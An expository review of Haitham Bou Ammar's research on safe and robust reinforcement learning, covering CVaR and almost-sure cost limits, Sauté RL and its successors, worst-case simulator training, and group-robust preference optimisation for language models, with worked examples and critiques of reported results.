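# Haitham Bou Ammar's research on safety constraints and robustness in learning agents

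## 2015 to 2020: from limits on average cost to limits on the worst outcomes

Safe reinforcement learning studies how a system can learn by trial and error without doing more harm than its designers allow. Haitham Bou Ammar, a machine learning researcher, has worked on this problem with many co-authors since at least 2015, when he was at the University of Pennsylvania. *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret* (Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton, 2015) presents a method that confines a learning controller to settings its designer has declared safe. By 2019 he had joined Huawei's research and development group in London and held an honorary lectureship at University College London, both listed as his affiliations in *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Abdullah, Ren and colleagues, 2019). According to an author note in AIhub's *Robot reinforcement learning*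 (2021), he led Huawei's reinforcement learning team in Britain. His main interests also include Bayesian optimisation (a way of finding good settings in few trials) and probabilistic modelling, according to AIhub's undated profile *Haitham Bou-Ammar*.

### Costs, budgets and penalties

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number that scores the result. The state changes and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. The agent's rule for picking actions is called its policy, and is now usually a neural network. The agent tries actions without being told which are correct, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to high total scores more likely. A simulated robot can fall over ten thousand times during training at no expense, but that many falls would be expensive with a real robot.

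A single score also makes it awkward to say what counts as too dangerous. An engineer who wants a robot arm to work quickly without hitting anyone could subtract points for each collision, but would then have to decide how many seconds of saved time a collision is worth. The constrained Markov decision process avoids that question by keeping two accounts. A Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version charges the agent a task cost at each step, which it should minimise, and a separate safety cost, a non-negative number for unsafe behaviour. The designer then sets a safety budget, *d*, for the whole episode. In the most common form of the problem, the agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected task cost among those that satisfy

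E[total safety cost] ≤ *d*.

This is the expected-cost constraint: across many episodes, the average total must stay within the budget.

Standard algorithms minimise one quantity and have no slot for a side condition. The usual remedy is the Lagrangian method, which folds the constraint into the objective:

minimise E[task cost] + λ × (E[total safety cost] − *d*), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ sets how much weight safety cost gets relative to task cost. Suppose a shortcut saves 3 units of task cost and adds 1 unit of safety cost. The shortcut lowers the weighted total by 1 when λ = 2 but raises it by 1 when λ = 4. Training typically alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ, raising it when the policy's safety cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below the limit.

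For convex problems, theory guarantees that some value of the multiplier λ gives the penalised problem the same optimal cost as the constrained one, but this guarantee does not extend to neural network policies. In *SAMBA*, a paper from Bou Ammar's Huawei team, Cowen-Rivers, Moens and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that their own method lacks it, and they set the multiplier by a schedule that had worked well in practice. Even when a suitable value exists, the policy can exceed the cost limit while λ is still rising towards it.

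### Three ways to read the same budget

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still far exceed that limit in some episodes. Suppose the limit is 10. Policy A has a cost of 0 with probability 0.9 and 60 with probability 0.1. Policy B has a cost of 0 with probability 0.9, 8 with probability 0.099 and 60 with probability 0.001.

| | Average cost | Average over the worst tenth | Worst episode |
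|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 6 (passes) | 60 (fails) | 60 (fails) |
| Policy B | 0.852 (passes) | 8.52 (passes) | 60 (fails) |

Policy A comfortably meets the expected-cost constraint, although one episode in ten has a cost six times the budget. Few people would call that safe if the cost represents damage to a robot or injury to someone near it.

The middle column is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR: the average cost over the worst (1 − α) share of outcomes. Here α is 0.9, so the worst share is a tenth. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues use the standard formula

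CVaR_α(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) },

where Z is the total safety cost and ν is a trial threshold. The formula looks roundabout, but it spares the algorithm from having to sort out in advance which episodes belong to the tail. For policy B, a threshold of 8 leaves an excess of 52 with probability 0.001. Dividing the expected excess, 0.052, by 0.1 gives 0.52, and adding the threshold back gives 8.52.

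A CVaR limit rejects policy A and accepts policy B, but how strict it is depends on α. Over the worst 1% of episodes, B's average cost is 13.2, which exceeds the budget, so a limit with α = 0.99 would reject B too. When α is zero, CVaR equals the ordinary average, and as α approaches one, it approaches the worst case. The designer has to choose α, since no algorithm can, and that choice matters as much as the choice of budget.

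The last column corresponds to the almost-sure constraint, which requires the total to stay within the budget with probability one. Both policies fail it, although B exceeds the budget in only one episode in a thousand. Bou Ammar's team later addressed this stricter requirement with a method called Sauté RL.

### 2015: fencing in the controller

The Pennsylvania paper used none of these limits. Bou Ammar and colleagues placed their constraints on the policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers that define the controller. For each task *t* with parameters α_t (a vector here, unrelated to the α of CVaR), they required

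A_t α_t ≤ b_t,

where the designer supplies the matrix A_t and the vector b_t. Geometrically these inequalities fence off a region of parameter space with flat walls. The authors suggest that such walls can stand in for limits on joint torque, acceleration or position.

The setting was lifelong learning, in which an agent meets a series of related tasks and reuses what it learned on earlier ones. Each task's parameters are a mixture of a few shared building blocks, so experience with one task improves the blocks for the others. But earlier methods updated these blocks without constraints, so an update that helped one task could make another task's controller dangerous. The 2015 algorithm first computes the update it would make without limits, then projects the result to the closest permitted point under a suitable measure of distance.

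"Sublinear regret" in the title means that the agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, R. Regret is the agent's accumulated loss minus the loss of the best single permitted choice, made with knowledge of all the tasks. Earlier lifelong methods had regret that grew in proportion to R, so the average regret per round did not shrink toward zero. The 2015 paper proves a bound proportional to √R, which means the bound on average regret per round shrinks as 1/√R. After 10,000 rounds, it is a tenth of what it was after 100. The proof treats each task's loss as linear around the previous solution. The authors acknowledge that this simplification is restrictive and soften it by choosing a new point for the approximation in every round.

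The hardest test used ten simulated quadrotors, small four-rotor aircraft, with different inertias. The agent had to stabilise each one by setting its rotor speeds. The new method reached parameters that satisfied the safety constraints after a single observation of a task. A standard policy gradient method took 545 observations, and PG-ELLA, a lifelong learner Bou Ammar published with other co-authors in 2014, took 510.

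The gap is less impressive than it looks, because projection keeps the new method inside the allowed region of parameters by construction, while the other methods had no information about the region and entered it only by chance. The test confirms that the projection works, but not that every controller in the region flies safely. That depends entirely on the engineer who chose the region. An engineer might be able to choose a safe region for a controller with a handful of parameters, but hardly anyone could say which combinations of a neural network's thousands of weights are dangerous. The later papers instead limit what the agent does.

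### 2019: training against the worst simulator

An agent that learns to respect a limit in a simulator may not respect it in the real world if the simulator is inaccurate. Abdullah and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. No simulator can capture a large city in full, and learning on the road would take far too many attempts. A policy closely adapted to one simulator may fail when friction or weight differs slightly from what it trained on.

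Their answer was to train against an adversary that controls the physics:

max over θ of { min over φ of E[total reward] }.

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters and φ for the parameters of the simulated world. The inner step searches for the physics under which a given policy earns the least reward, and the outer step improves the policy under that physics. This worst-case objective has no safety budget; it protects task reward against a wrong model of the world. The 2024 work on language models uses the same max-min form, with groups of people in place of simulators.

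An unrestricted adversary could create an environment in which no policy works. The method therefore keeps the adversary within a ball around a reference simulator and measures distance from the centre with the Wasserstein metric, also known as the earth mover's distance. If two probability distributions are two heaps of sand, the metric is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved times the distance it moves. A model of a machine may be slightly wrong all the time or badly wrong once in a while, and a limit on this metric allows for either kind of error. The radius of the ball, ε, sets how much error the policy has to withstand.

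They first define the ball by limiting the distance at every combination of state and action, which in a continuous world means infinitely many constraints. To make the problem computable, they instead limit the average distance over the states and actions that a policy acting at random visits. This looser ball lets the adversary distort the physics heavily in a few places if it leaves the rest alone, and the places that a skilled policy visits may count for little in the average. "Worst case" here means the worst simulator that satisfies the average limit, or at least the worst one the search finds.

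The researchers first used a neural network to model the physics, but the adversary found worst cases that no physical system could produce. In a standard exercise where a cart balances a pole, the pole's angle changed although it had no angular speed. The problem grew with the complexity of the robot. The researchers therefore restricted the adversary to changing the parameters of an existing simulator, such as pole length, ground friction, or the density of a robot's torso. The simulator's own equations still produce the motion, so the worst case remains physically possible. However, the method cannot account for errors that no parameter represents, such as a loose cable.

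The algorithm needs to know which changes to the simulator's parameters hurt the policy most, but the simulator doesn't supply derivatives. The algorithm estimates them by making small random changes to the parameters, running episodes, and weighting each change by the reward that followed. A quadratic approximation of the ball of permitted parameters then gives a formula for the most damaging step. Once the search for bad physics has settled, a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), improves the policy under the physics that the search found, and the cycle repeats.

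Abdullah and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine. On the pole-balancing task, they varied the pole's length from 0.3 to 3.0, deliberately going beyond the ball, and their method earned higher average rewards than two standard algorithms and two earlier robust ones. It also outperformed them on a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker when the torso's density varied, though the researchers observed a trade-off between robustness and peak performance in these more complex systems. Enlarging the ball widened the range of conditions a policy could handle.

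The most demanding test used 1,000 variants of each robot and changed all the physical parameters at once, 11 for the hopper and 21 for a running robot called HalfCheetah. On the hopper, returns clustered around 1,000 for PPO alone and around 3,000 for the robust policy. On HalfCheetah, the robust policy's returns clustered around 4,500, while PPO's were spread almost evenly across the range. The robust policy achieved these returns even when the adversary had controlled only friction and torso density during training, and its returns rose further when the adversary controlled all the parameters.

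Those are large gains, but over an algorithm that wasn't designed for robustness. The paper lacks a more important comparison with a simpler method, published by Rajeswaran and others in 2017, that samples many simulators and trains on the worst episodes. Abdullah and colleagues argue that sampling becomes impractical once more than a few parameters vary, and they present the 1,000-variant tests as evidence. The tests show that their own method handles many parameters, but they didn't test whether sampling does, because they couldn't find code for the 2017 method and didn't write their own. They left trials on physical hardware to future work.

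### 2020: a limit on the tail

The 2019 method requires an existing adjustable simulator. SAMBA, short for Safe Model-Based and Active reinforcement learning, starts with a random policy and no data, and builds its own model as it goes. The model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the outcome of an action from similar past cases and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The uncertainty grows with distance from known data.

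Cowen-Rivers and colleagues train the agent in two loops. In the outer loop, the agent acts in the environment, adds the results to its data and refits its model of the environment. In the inner loop, it trains inside the model, where mistakes do no damage. There it adjusts its policy to lower the task cost and collect an exploration bonus while keeping the CVaR of its safety cost under a limit. Training inside the model reduces the data needed from the environment, but it is also a weak point of the safety constraint, because the CVaR is computed from simulated episodes. If the model is wrong about a hazard, a policy that meets the limit in simulation can still exceed it in the environment.

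Exploration methods commonly send an agent wherever its model is most uncertain. An agent that has been avoiding hazards has little data about them, so its model is most uncertain there and these methods would send it straight to them. SAMBA's exploration bonus instead leads the agent to explore around the edges of the region it already has data on. For a candidate state and action, the algorithm removes each past observation in turn, measures how far the model's prediction shifts, and averages the shifts. Far from any data, removing a single point changes almost nothing, so the bonus is close to zero. Near the data, removing a point changes the prediction more, so the bonus is higher.

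Familiar states are safe only if most of the data came from safe states. The authors acknowledge this and rely on the CVaR constraint to ensure it. But in the first rounds, the policy is random and the model is barely trained, so the constraint does little to ensure this.

They compared SAMBA with other methods on three simulated tasks, each with a marked-off unsafe region: a pendulum, a double pendulum on a cart, and a robot arm reaching for a target. These are the pendulum results for five of the ten methods, with the last column averaged over three runs of 10,000 evaluation steps:

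| Method | Training samples | Steps in the unsafe region |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,000,000 | 3,600 |
| PPO with a safety constraint | 1,000,000 | 1,700 |
| Model-based learner | 2,000 | 2,800 |
| Model-based learner with a safety constraint | 1,800 | 1,700 |
| SAMBA | 1,600 | 1,500 |

On the pendulum, SAMBA used about 1,600 samples, while the model-free methods, which learn without building a model of their surroundings, used a million. The million looks like a fixed training allowance, since all five model-free methods have exactly that figure on all three tasks, so the ratio of roughly 600 to 1 is best taken as an order of magnitude. The saving is still real, and most of it comes from the model. The same learner with a safety constraint but no exploration bonus needed about 1,800 samples on the pendulum, and as many as SAMBA on the robot arm. On the pendulum, adding the bonus cut samples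 by about a tenth and unsafe steps from 1,700 to 1,500. The difference in unsafe steps could be noise, since each method was run only three times and the table gives no measure of spread.

The test of the CVaR limit gives the bonus better support. On the double pendulum, SAMBA was the only one of the ten methods to meet that limit. Two model-free methods with safety constraints kept their average cost within the limit but exceeded the CVaR limit, as policy A does. The model-based learner without the bonus exceeded both. SAMBA met the CVaR limit only narrowly, with a quarter of its episodes costing 0.24 or more against a limit of 0.25. On the robot arm, PPO with a safety constraint also met the CVaR limit. SAMBA had by far the lowest safety costs on that task, but also the poorest task performance of any method that completed training. The authors point out this trade-off between returns and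 safety.

SAMBA's policy spent fifteen per cent of evaluation steps in the unsafe region, which is a lot for a policy described as safe. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that a CVaR constraint limits the average cost of bad outcomes beyond a chosen level of risk but doesn't forbid violations. Ruling out violations would require either strong assumptions about how the environment behaves or an initial policy already known to be safe. SAMBA assumes neither, and none of the methods it was compared with eliminated violations either.

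## 2021 and 2022: limits that must hold in every episode

A CVaR limit like SAMBA's still allows rare episodes that go far over budget. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) argue that this is unacceptable for some tasks. They write that landing a plane safely with a probability of 0.99 may not be good enough, and that a self-driving car that keeps to its lane only on average could cause a catastrophe. They set out instead to satisfy a constraint that holds almost surely, meaning with probability one. Six of the seven authors, including Bou Ammar, were at Huawei's British research arm.

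The year before, Bou Ammar had worked on another approach to strict limits with Puze Liu, Davide Tateo and Jan Peters of the Technical University of Darmstadt. In their method, ATACOM, an engineer writes each limit as an equation, such as one that keeps the tip of a robot's arm level with a table. The positions that satisfy the equations form a surface, and the robot can choose only motions along it. In simulated air hockey, the method learned good policies quickly and kept violations small. It could not eliminate them because a digital controller acts at intervals, and each short step along a curved surface ends slightly off it.

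Before using ATACOM, an engineer must write each limit as a differentiable function of quantities that the robot controls directly, and must have either a model of how the robot moves or a controller that can track the chosen motion. In a Darmstadt master's thesis, *Handling Long-Term Constraints And Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Günster (2024) accepts that engineers usually know their robot's dynamics. But the limits can be hard to write down, especially when a robot must start avoiding a hazard long before reaching it. ATACOM also ensures safety only one step at a time. In their AIhub article, Liu and the other developers compare this problem to prey that dodges each predator but ends up trapped by the group.

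### 2022: the remaining budget as part of the state

Sauté, short for "safety augmented", requires far less prior knowledge. The agent receives a safety cost after each step and needs no equation for the hazard. It also observes how much of its safety budget is left. Control engineers had already used this technique for systems whose equations they knew, and Sootla and colleagues adapted it to random environments that the agent must learn about by trial and error.

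Let l be the safety cost of a step and γ the safety discount factor, which makes later costs count for less when it is below one. The budget d limits the discounted total:

l₀ + γl₁ + γ²l₂ + … ≤ d.

Subtracting the costs so far from d gives the unspent budget, w. At step t, w falls by γᵗl, so an agent that tracked w would also have to track the time. Dividing by γᵗ removes the clock. If z = w/γᵗ, its next value is

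z′ = (w − γᵗl)/γᵗ⁺¹ = (z − l)/γ, starting from z = d.

This z is the safety state. Its next value depends only on its present value and the current step's cost, so adding z to the agent's observations keeps the problem a Markov decision process that standard algorithms can handle.

Safety costs are never negative, so an agent that has overspent cannot earn the budget back. Keeping the episode's total within d is therefore the same as keeping z at or above zero at every step. Swapping one constraint for a check at every step may look like a bad bargain, but the check needs only the current z, which means that the task cost can absorb it:

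new task cost = ordinary task cost if z ≥ 0, infinity if z < 0.

Suppose the budget is 10, γ is 1, and three steps cost 3, 4 and 5.

| Step | z before | Safety cost | z after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | −2 |

The total is now 12, and the agent incurs an infinite cost. Under an expected-cost constraint, a lower-cost episode could offset this one. Here, no other episode can offset it, because an infinite cost with any probability above zero makes the average infinite. An agent that observes z = 3 before the third step can look for a slower route with a cost of 3 or less.

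The team programmed the method as a wrapper around the simulator and barely changed the learning algorithms. This let them apply it to three model-free algorithms (PPO, TRPO and SAC) and two that learn a model of their surroundings.

### From an infinite penalty to a finite one

Sootla and colleagues first show that, in an environment without randomness, the reshaped problem and the original constrained problem have the same optimal policies. For random environments, they prove that if the infinite-penalty problem has an optimal policy with finite expected cost, that policy is also the best of those that stay within the budget with probability one. The proof is short, since a finite expected cost means that the infinite penalty has probability zero. But if every policy has some chance of going over budget, however small, then every policy has infinite expected cost and the theorem does not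 apply. This would happen if a strong enough gust could always blow a drone into a wall and one collision used up more than the budget.

No algorithm can train on infinite costs, so Sauté replaces infinity with a number n and assigns a cost of n at every step while z is below zero. The authors prove that the Bellman equation holds for any finite n. This equation defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it, and most reinforcement learning algorithms depend on it. They also prove that an optimal policy needs to know only the current state and z. The proofs assume bounded costs that satisfy a mild continuity condition, a closed and bounded set of actions, and transition probabilities that vary continuously with state and action. As n grows, the lowest achievable cost rises towards that of the infinite-penalty problem.

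That last result concerns a limit, while an actual agent trains with one particular n. In the double-pendulum experiments, n was 200 and the task discount factor was 0.99. If an agent goes over budget immediately and the episode never ends, its penalties add up to

200 + 200 × 0.99 + 200 × 0.99² + … = 200 / (1 − 0.99) = 20,000.

With the experiment's actual limit of 200 steps, the sum is about 17,300. A one-in-100,000 chance of a 20,000 penalty adds only 0.2 to the expected cost. Ordinary task costs in this experiment lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the optimal policy for n = 200 would take that risk to save a little over 0.002 per step.

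A finite n is thus a penalty, much like the multiplier λ in the Lagrangian method, except that it applies when the agent is over budget rather than to each unit of safety cost. Raising n increases the penalty for a given risk, but a small enough risk will still be worth taking. The authors acknowledge that a large n may approximate the almost-sure problem poorly in some settings. Sootla is less guarded in *Sauté RL*, the slides for a conference talk on the paper, and lists "a guarantee for safety almost surely" among the conclusions. The theorem guarantees this for an exact solution of the infinite-penalty problem, which none of the trained agents had.

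### Tests on pendulums and driving robots

The researchers trained most methods with five random seeds and tested the policies on 100 episodes per seed. On the pendulum swing-up task, with a budget of 30, the sautéed versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC never went over budget. Their Lagrangian counterparts did, as did CPO, which builds a limit on average cost into each policy update. On the double pendulum, the methods with average limits learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Their average met the limit, but individual episodes varied widely.

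Sootla and colleagues describe the pendulum policies as safe "with probability 1", which no finite test can establish. A policy that exceeds its budget once in 1,000 episodes on average has about a 61% chance of completing 500 episodes without a violation. Each seed had only 100 episodes, and a policy that exceeds its budget once in 100 episodes on average would complete that many without a violation 37% of the time.

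The hardest tests came from Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots drive to a goal past hazards. The team kept the hazard in a fixed place, because random placement might have made some layouts unsolvable. These are the results for the simpler of two robots, measured on training episodes with a budget of 20:

| Method | Average safety cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Task score |
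|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without a limit | 16.2 | 52 | 55 | 2.89 |
| TRPO, Lagrangian limit on the average | 19.2 | 52 | 55 | 2.96 |
| TRPO, CVaR limit on the worst 1% | 0.9 | 0 | 33 | 2.90 |
| Sauté TRPO | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.77 |

Sauté had far fewer bad episodes and performed slightly worse on the task. The researchers had set the budget near the average cost of the unconstrained agent, so the Lagrangian method had almost nothing to correct. The table is therefore better evidence of how little a limit on average cost can restrict an agent than of which algorithm better enforces its own limit. The CVaR row is the fairer comparison, and Sauté still did better in the highest-cost episodes. In the separate tests after training, however, its policy exceeded the budget in a few episodes and sacrificed the task to stay safe in a few others.

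Raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outlying episodes on the double pendulum, but more outliers appeared at 10,000 and 100,000, even though the theory relies on n growing without limit. The researchers attribute this to numerical problems, since the penalty is then far larger than ordinary costs, which lie between 0 and 1. They also note that the differences were small.

Because the budget is the starting value of z, a user can change it without retraining. When tested with budgets of 40 and 80, policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well as policies trained for those budgets, except that some episodes went over budget. Drawing a new budget between 5 and 100 for each training episode gave safer results.

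### Simmer: starting with a smaller budget

Sauté's theorems concern the finished policy. During training, an agent without prior knowledge has to go over budget to find out which actions are dangerous, and the Sauté paper left this problem open. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues proposed a partial remedy called Simmer in a follow-up paper, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022). They had noticed that agents with smaller budgets usually produced smaller bursts of safety cost. Simmer therefore starts training with a strict budget and raises it gradually to the target.

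They designed two ways to control the increase. The first is a proportional-integral (PI) controller, a standard engineering device for keeping a quantity near a set value. The user supplies a timetable of reference budgets. After each round of training, the controller subtracts the observed cost from the reference budget to get an error e, and changes the budget by

K_p × e + K_i × (sum of recent errors),

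up to a maximum step. For an almost-sure constraint, the observed cost is the highest of any episode in the round. If costs are below the reference, the budget rises; if they are above it, the budget falls. The sum makes the controller respond to small errors that persist.

The second scheduler learns when to lower, keep or raise the budget using Q-learning, a simple reinforcement learning method. When costs are well above the current budget, the scheduler earns 2 points for lowering the budget and loses 1 for anything else. When costs are well below it, the scheduler earns 2 for raising the budget and 1 for keeping it, and loses 1 for lowering it. The user has to supply a list of possible budgets but not a timetable.

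On the pendulum, both schedulers reduced the number of training episodes that exceeded the budget, compared with Sauté PPO. The PI controller did better, but it started with more information. Neither prevented an initial burst of violations, which Sootla and colleagues consider inevitable for their model-free approach without further assumptions about the environment. They offer no provable guarantee of safety, and they tested the two automatic schedulers only on this simple task.

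The paper also returned to limits on average cost, where the safety state was also useful. In the authors' example, a robot can take either of two safe paths through a hazard. The paths cross, and a robot that switches paths at the crossing may exceed its budget. At that point it needs to know how much of the budget it has already used, which its position alone does not reveal. The authors add that when costs are sparse, an agent without the safety state learns about a violation only after the episode, while the safety state shows the distance to the limit throughout. On the pendulum, a Lagrangian version of PPO struggled to converge at default settings, but with the safety state added, its average cost almost never exceeded the limit and scheduling the budget was largely unnecessary.

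On six standard Safety Gym tasks, they added the safety state and a fixed schedule of safety budgets (10, 15, 20 and 25) to a strong Lagrangian method. The rate of safety cost over all of training fell by between 22% and 30%. Much of that reduction follows from the schedule itself. If the four stages are equally long, the average budget is 17.5, which is 30% below 25, so an agent that used its full budget at each stage would achieve about the same reduction. The reduction in harm during training is still real, and final returns were similar on most tasks, though on one they fell from 27.5 to 24.0. The method also needs more samples, because the agent in effect learns a series of policies.

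### Later tests of the safety state

Later researchers have mostly kept the safety state and replaced Sauté's penalty. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, object that the penalty is the same whether an agent exceeds its budget by a little or a lot, so the agent may learn little from a violation about how to improve. They credit this point to a 2024 paper by Jiang and others, whose penalty grows with the cost incurred. They also point out that dynamic programming, the principle behind the Bellman equation, cannot optimise an all-or-nothing objective over an unlimited discounted horizon. This second objection applies to the exact almost-sure problem. The Sauté proof still holds for finite n, but a finite n does not guarantee that the agent stays within its budget with probability one.

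Moghimi and Ávila Pires also tested Sauté PPO, using the version in a public library called OmniSafe. They trained each method five times on each task, tested each run on 1,000 episodes and set a budget of 25. Here are four of the 22 tasks, with 95% confidence intervals for cost:

| Task | Sauté PPO: return | Sauté PPO: average cost | Lagrangian PPO: return | Lagrangian PPO: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
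| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 2,793 | 17.1 ± 0.2 | 3,024 | 17.3 ± 1.3 |
| Ant, speed limit | 2,711 | 17.5 ± 0.4 | 3,167 | 27.9 ± 3.7 |
| PointGoal1, navigation | 6.2 | 21.1 ± 3.3 | 16.0 | 21.1 ± 2.4 |
| CarButton2, navigation | 0.0 | 40.0 ± 10.6 | 0.4 | 52.7 ± 15.2 |

Sauté kept its average cost below 25 on all six tasks with a speed limit, while Lagrangian PPO did so on only three. On the 16 navigation tasks, Sauté's average exceeded 25 on six and Lagrangian PPO's on seven, and Sauté earned lower returns than Lagrangian PPO on 15. These results fall far short of the almost-sure constraint, because a policy whose true average is over budget cannot stay within budget in every episode. However, most of the intervals are wide, and CarButton2 is the only task where Sauté's interval lies entirely above 25.

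The test may also understate what Sauté can do. The original team had found that Sauté lost less performance with TRPO than with PPO, and the settings listed for the new search covered discount factors and learning rates but not n. It is also unclear whether any policy could meet an almost-sure limit on the navigation tasks, where Moghimi and Ávila Pires kept the benchmark's random layouts. None of the five versions of their own method stayed within budget in every test episode on any of those tasks. If no policy can meet the limit, the condition in Sauté's theorem fails.

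Their method, UCP, keeps the safety state but limits the expected excess over the budget, E[max(total safety cost − budget, 0)]. Unlike Sauté's penalty, this excess grows with the size of the violation. On a driving task with a budget of 25, a version of UCP with an average-cost limit and no safety state went over budget in 29% of episodes. Adding the safety state, which tracks the remaining budget, did not reduce violations, with 33% of episodes over budget. Replacing the average-cost limit with the limit on expected excess then cut the rate to 0.7%, while the return fell from 36.8 to 30.1.

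Results in the Sauté paper suggest that the need for the safety state, z, depends on the task, although the Simmer paper had expressed no doubt that it was needed. Removing z did little harm on the single pendulum, where every episode started from nearly the same position and the agent used its budget in a similar way each time. On the double pendulum, the agent without z left much of its budget unused and performed the task worse.

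UCP also handles several constraints at once, which Sauté did not address. It gives each kind of cost its own safety state, critic (a learned function that predicts future costs) and multiplier. On a task with three kinds of cost, this version earned a return of 14.2 with a total cost of 12.5, while the version with a single combined cost earned a return of 12.5 with a total cost of 17.2. Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that tracking undiscounted costs worked much better than the discounted update in Sauté's derivation. This does not undermine Sauté's published results, because the original experiments had already set γ to one.

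The Sauté paper also raised the concern that extra state variables make learning less sample-efficient, and suggested exploiting the known rule that z follows. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) do this for problems with finitely many states and actions in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*. Their algorithm can calculate the next safety state, so it has to estimate only how the original environment behaves. They replace the infinite penalty with one that grows at a limited rate, and prove that regret and total constraint violation both grow roughly in proportion to √T over T steps, so the average violation per step shrinks towards zero. This learning result is stronger than Sauté's, but the constraint is weaker because good steps can offset bad ones.

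Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept a positive budget for battery use or wear, but argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, so the limit there should be zero. This applies to Sauté too, since an almost-sure budget of 10 allows 10 units of harm in every episode. With a budget of zero, z stays at zero until the first violation, so the agent gets no warning from it and Sauté would have to rely entirely on its penalty. Wagner and colleagues report that under zero-cost limits, existing model-free methods, including Lagrangian ones, often either remain unsafe or barely perform the task. Their method requires each update to achieve a set fraction of the largest available reduction in safety cost, and leaves the rest of the update free to improve task performance. They prove that an idealised version reaches zero cost in finite problems where a zero-cost policy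 exists, but the practical algorithm only approximates this version. They also assume that training takes place in simulation or another controlled setting, where violations do no harm.

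## 2024: fitting a language model to the worst-served group

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied the worst-case objective of the 2019 simulator work to language models. The aim was to fine-tune a model to suit whichever group it serves worst. Bou Ammar was one of seven authors. The paper came mainly from University College London, where its corresponding author, Shyam Sundhar Ramesh, worked.

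### Learning from pairs of answers

A language model is also a policy, because it observes a prompt and chooses a response. Developers often fine-tune it on human preferences, which they collect by asking people to choose between two responses to the same prompt. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and others introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model.

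DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before this training. For each pair of responses it computes

h = log[π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)],

where π is the probability that the model gives a response and π_ref is the copy's probability. A positive h means that training has shifted the model towards the preferred response. The loss is

L = average of −log σ(βh), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

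σ(βh) is the predicted probability that people prefer the first response. A larger β keeps the model closer to the copy. Before training, h is zero, so the prediction is ½ and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693.

Pooling everyone's choices favours the majority. Suppose people disagree about whether social media platforms need stricter rules. One group supplies 80% of the comparisons and always prefers "yes", while the other group always prefers "no". The pooled loss is lowest when the model predicts "yes" with probability 0.8. The majority's loss is then −ln 0.8, or 0.22, and the minority's is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Training has more than doubled the minority's loss. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) traces this kind of failure to the training objective and argues that corrections after deployment leave the cause in place.

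### A game between the model and the weights

Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name to the prompt and replace the pooled loss with the largest group loss:

min over π of { max over g of L_g(π) },

where L_g is the DPO loss on group g's comparisons. They also write this as a game,

min over π of { max over q of Σ q_g L_g(π) },

in which the weights q_g are non-negative and add up to one. The two forms are equal because an opponent who wants the highest weighted loss would put all the weight on the worst group. In training, the opponent moves gradually. It multiplies each weight by the exponential of that group's loss times a step size, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

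Suppose two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.9 and 0.3, and the step size is 1. Their new weights are proportional to 0.5e^0.9 = 1.23 and 0.5e^0.3 = 0.67, or about 0.65 and 0.35 after rescaling. If the losses stayed the same, another round would give 0.77 and 0.23. The model's next updates would therefore give more weight to the first group, which should reduce its loss.

Computing every group's full loss at each step would be slow, so the algorithm draws one comparison at a time, choosing groups in proportion to the size of their data. It updates only that group's weight, then rescales the weights. To correct for group size, it multiplies the loss by N/N_g, the total number of comparisons divided by the number from that group. A group with a fifth of the data comes up in one step out of five, but each of its comparisons counts five times. The loss has to be the negative log-likelihood,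 as above. The paper drops the minus sign in places, and following those lines literally would shift weight towards the best-served group.

The authors prove that the expected gap between the algorithm's worst-group loss and the lowest achievable one is at most O(T^(−1/2)) after T steps, so halving this bound takes four times as many steps. The bound is looser when the smallest group makes up less of the data. The proof applies to the parameters averaged over training and requires a convex loss. DPO's loss is convex when developers train only a language model's last layer, so the proof doesn't cover the authors' language model experiment, which trained all the layers.

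Naming the group in the prompt matters as much as weighting the groups. If the prompt didn't name the group, the model in the social media example would have to give both groups the same answer, and the lowest worst-group loss it could reach would be 0.693, which it already had before training. With the group named, the model can favour "yes" for one group and "no" for the other. A flexible enough model with plenty of data could then fit both groups under ordinary DPO. Weighting helps when one group has little data or preferences that are harder to learn. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no significant advantage when groups are balanced and similarly difficult. A deployed model would also need each user's group as an input.

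### Artificial groups and five countries

The first experiments used two artificial groups with mirrored rewards, 300 comparisons and 20 random seeds. The researchers tested both DPO and identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant whose squared loss pulls h towards a fixed target of 1/(2β) to limit overfitting. In the hardest setting, one group supplied 20% of the data and the other 80%, and the groups differed in how easy their choices were to learn. Here, the group-robust versions had lower worst-group losses than the ordinary versions and than versions that gave more weight to comparisons from small groups.

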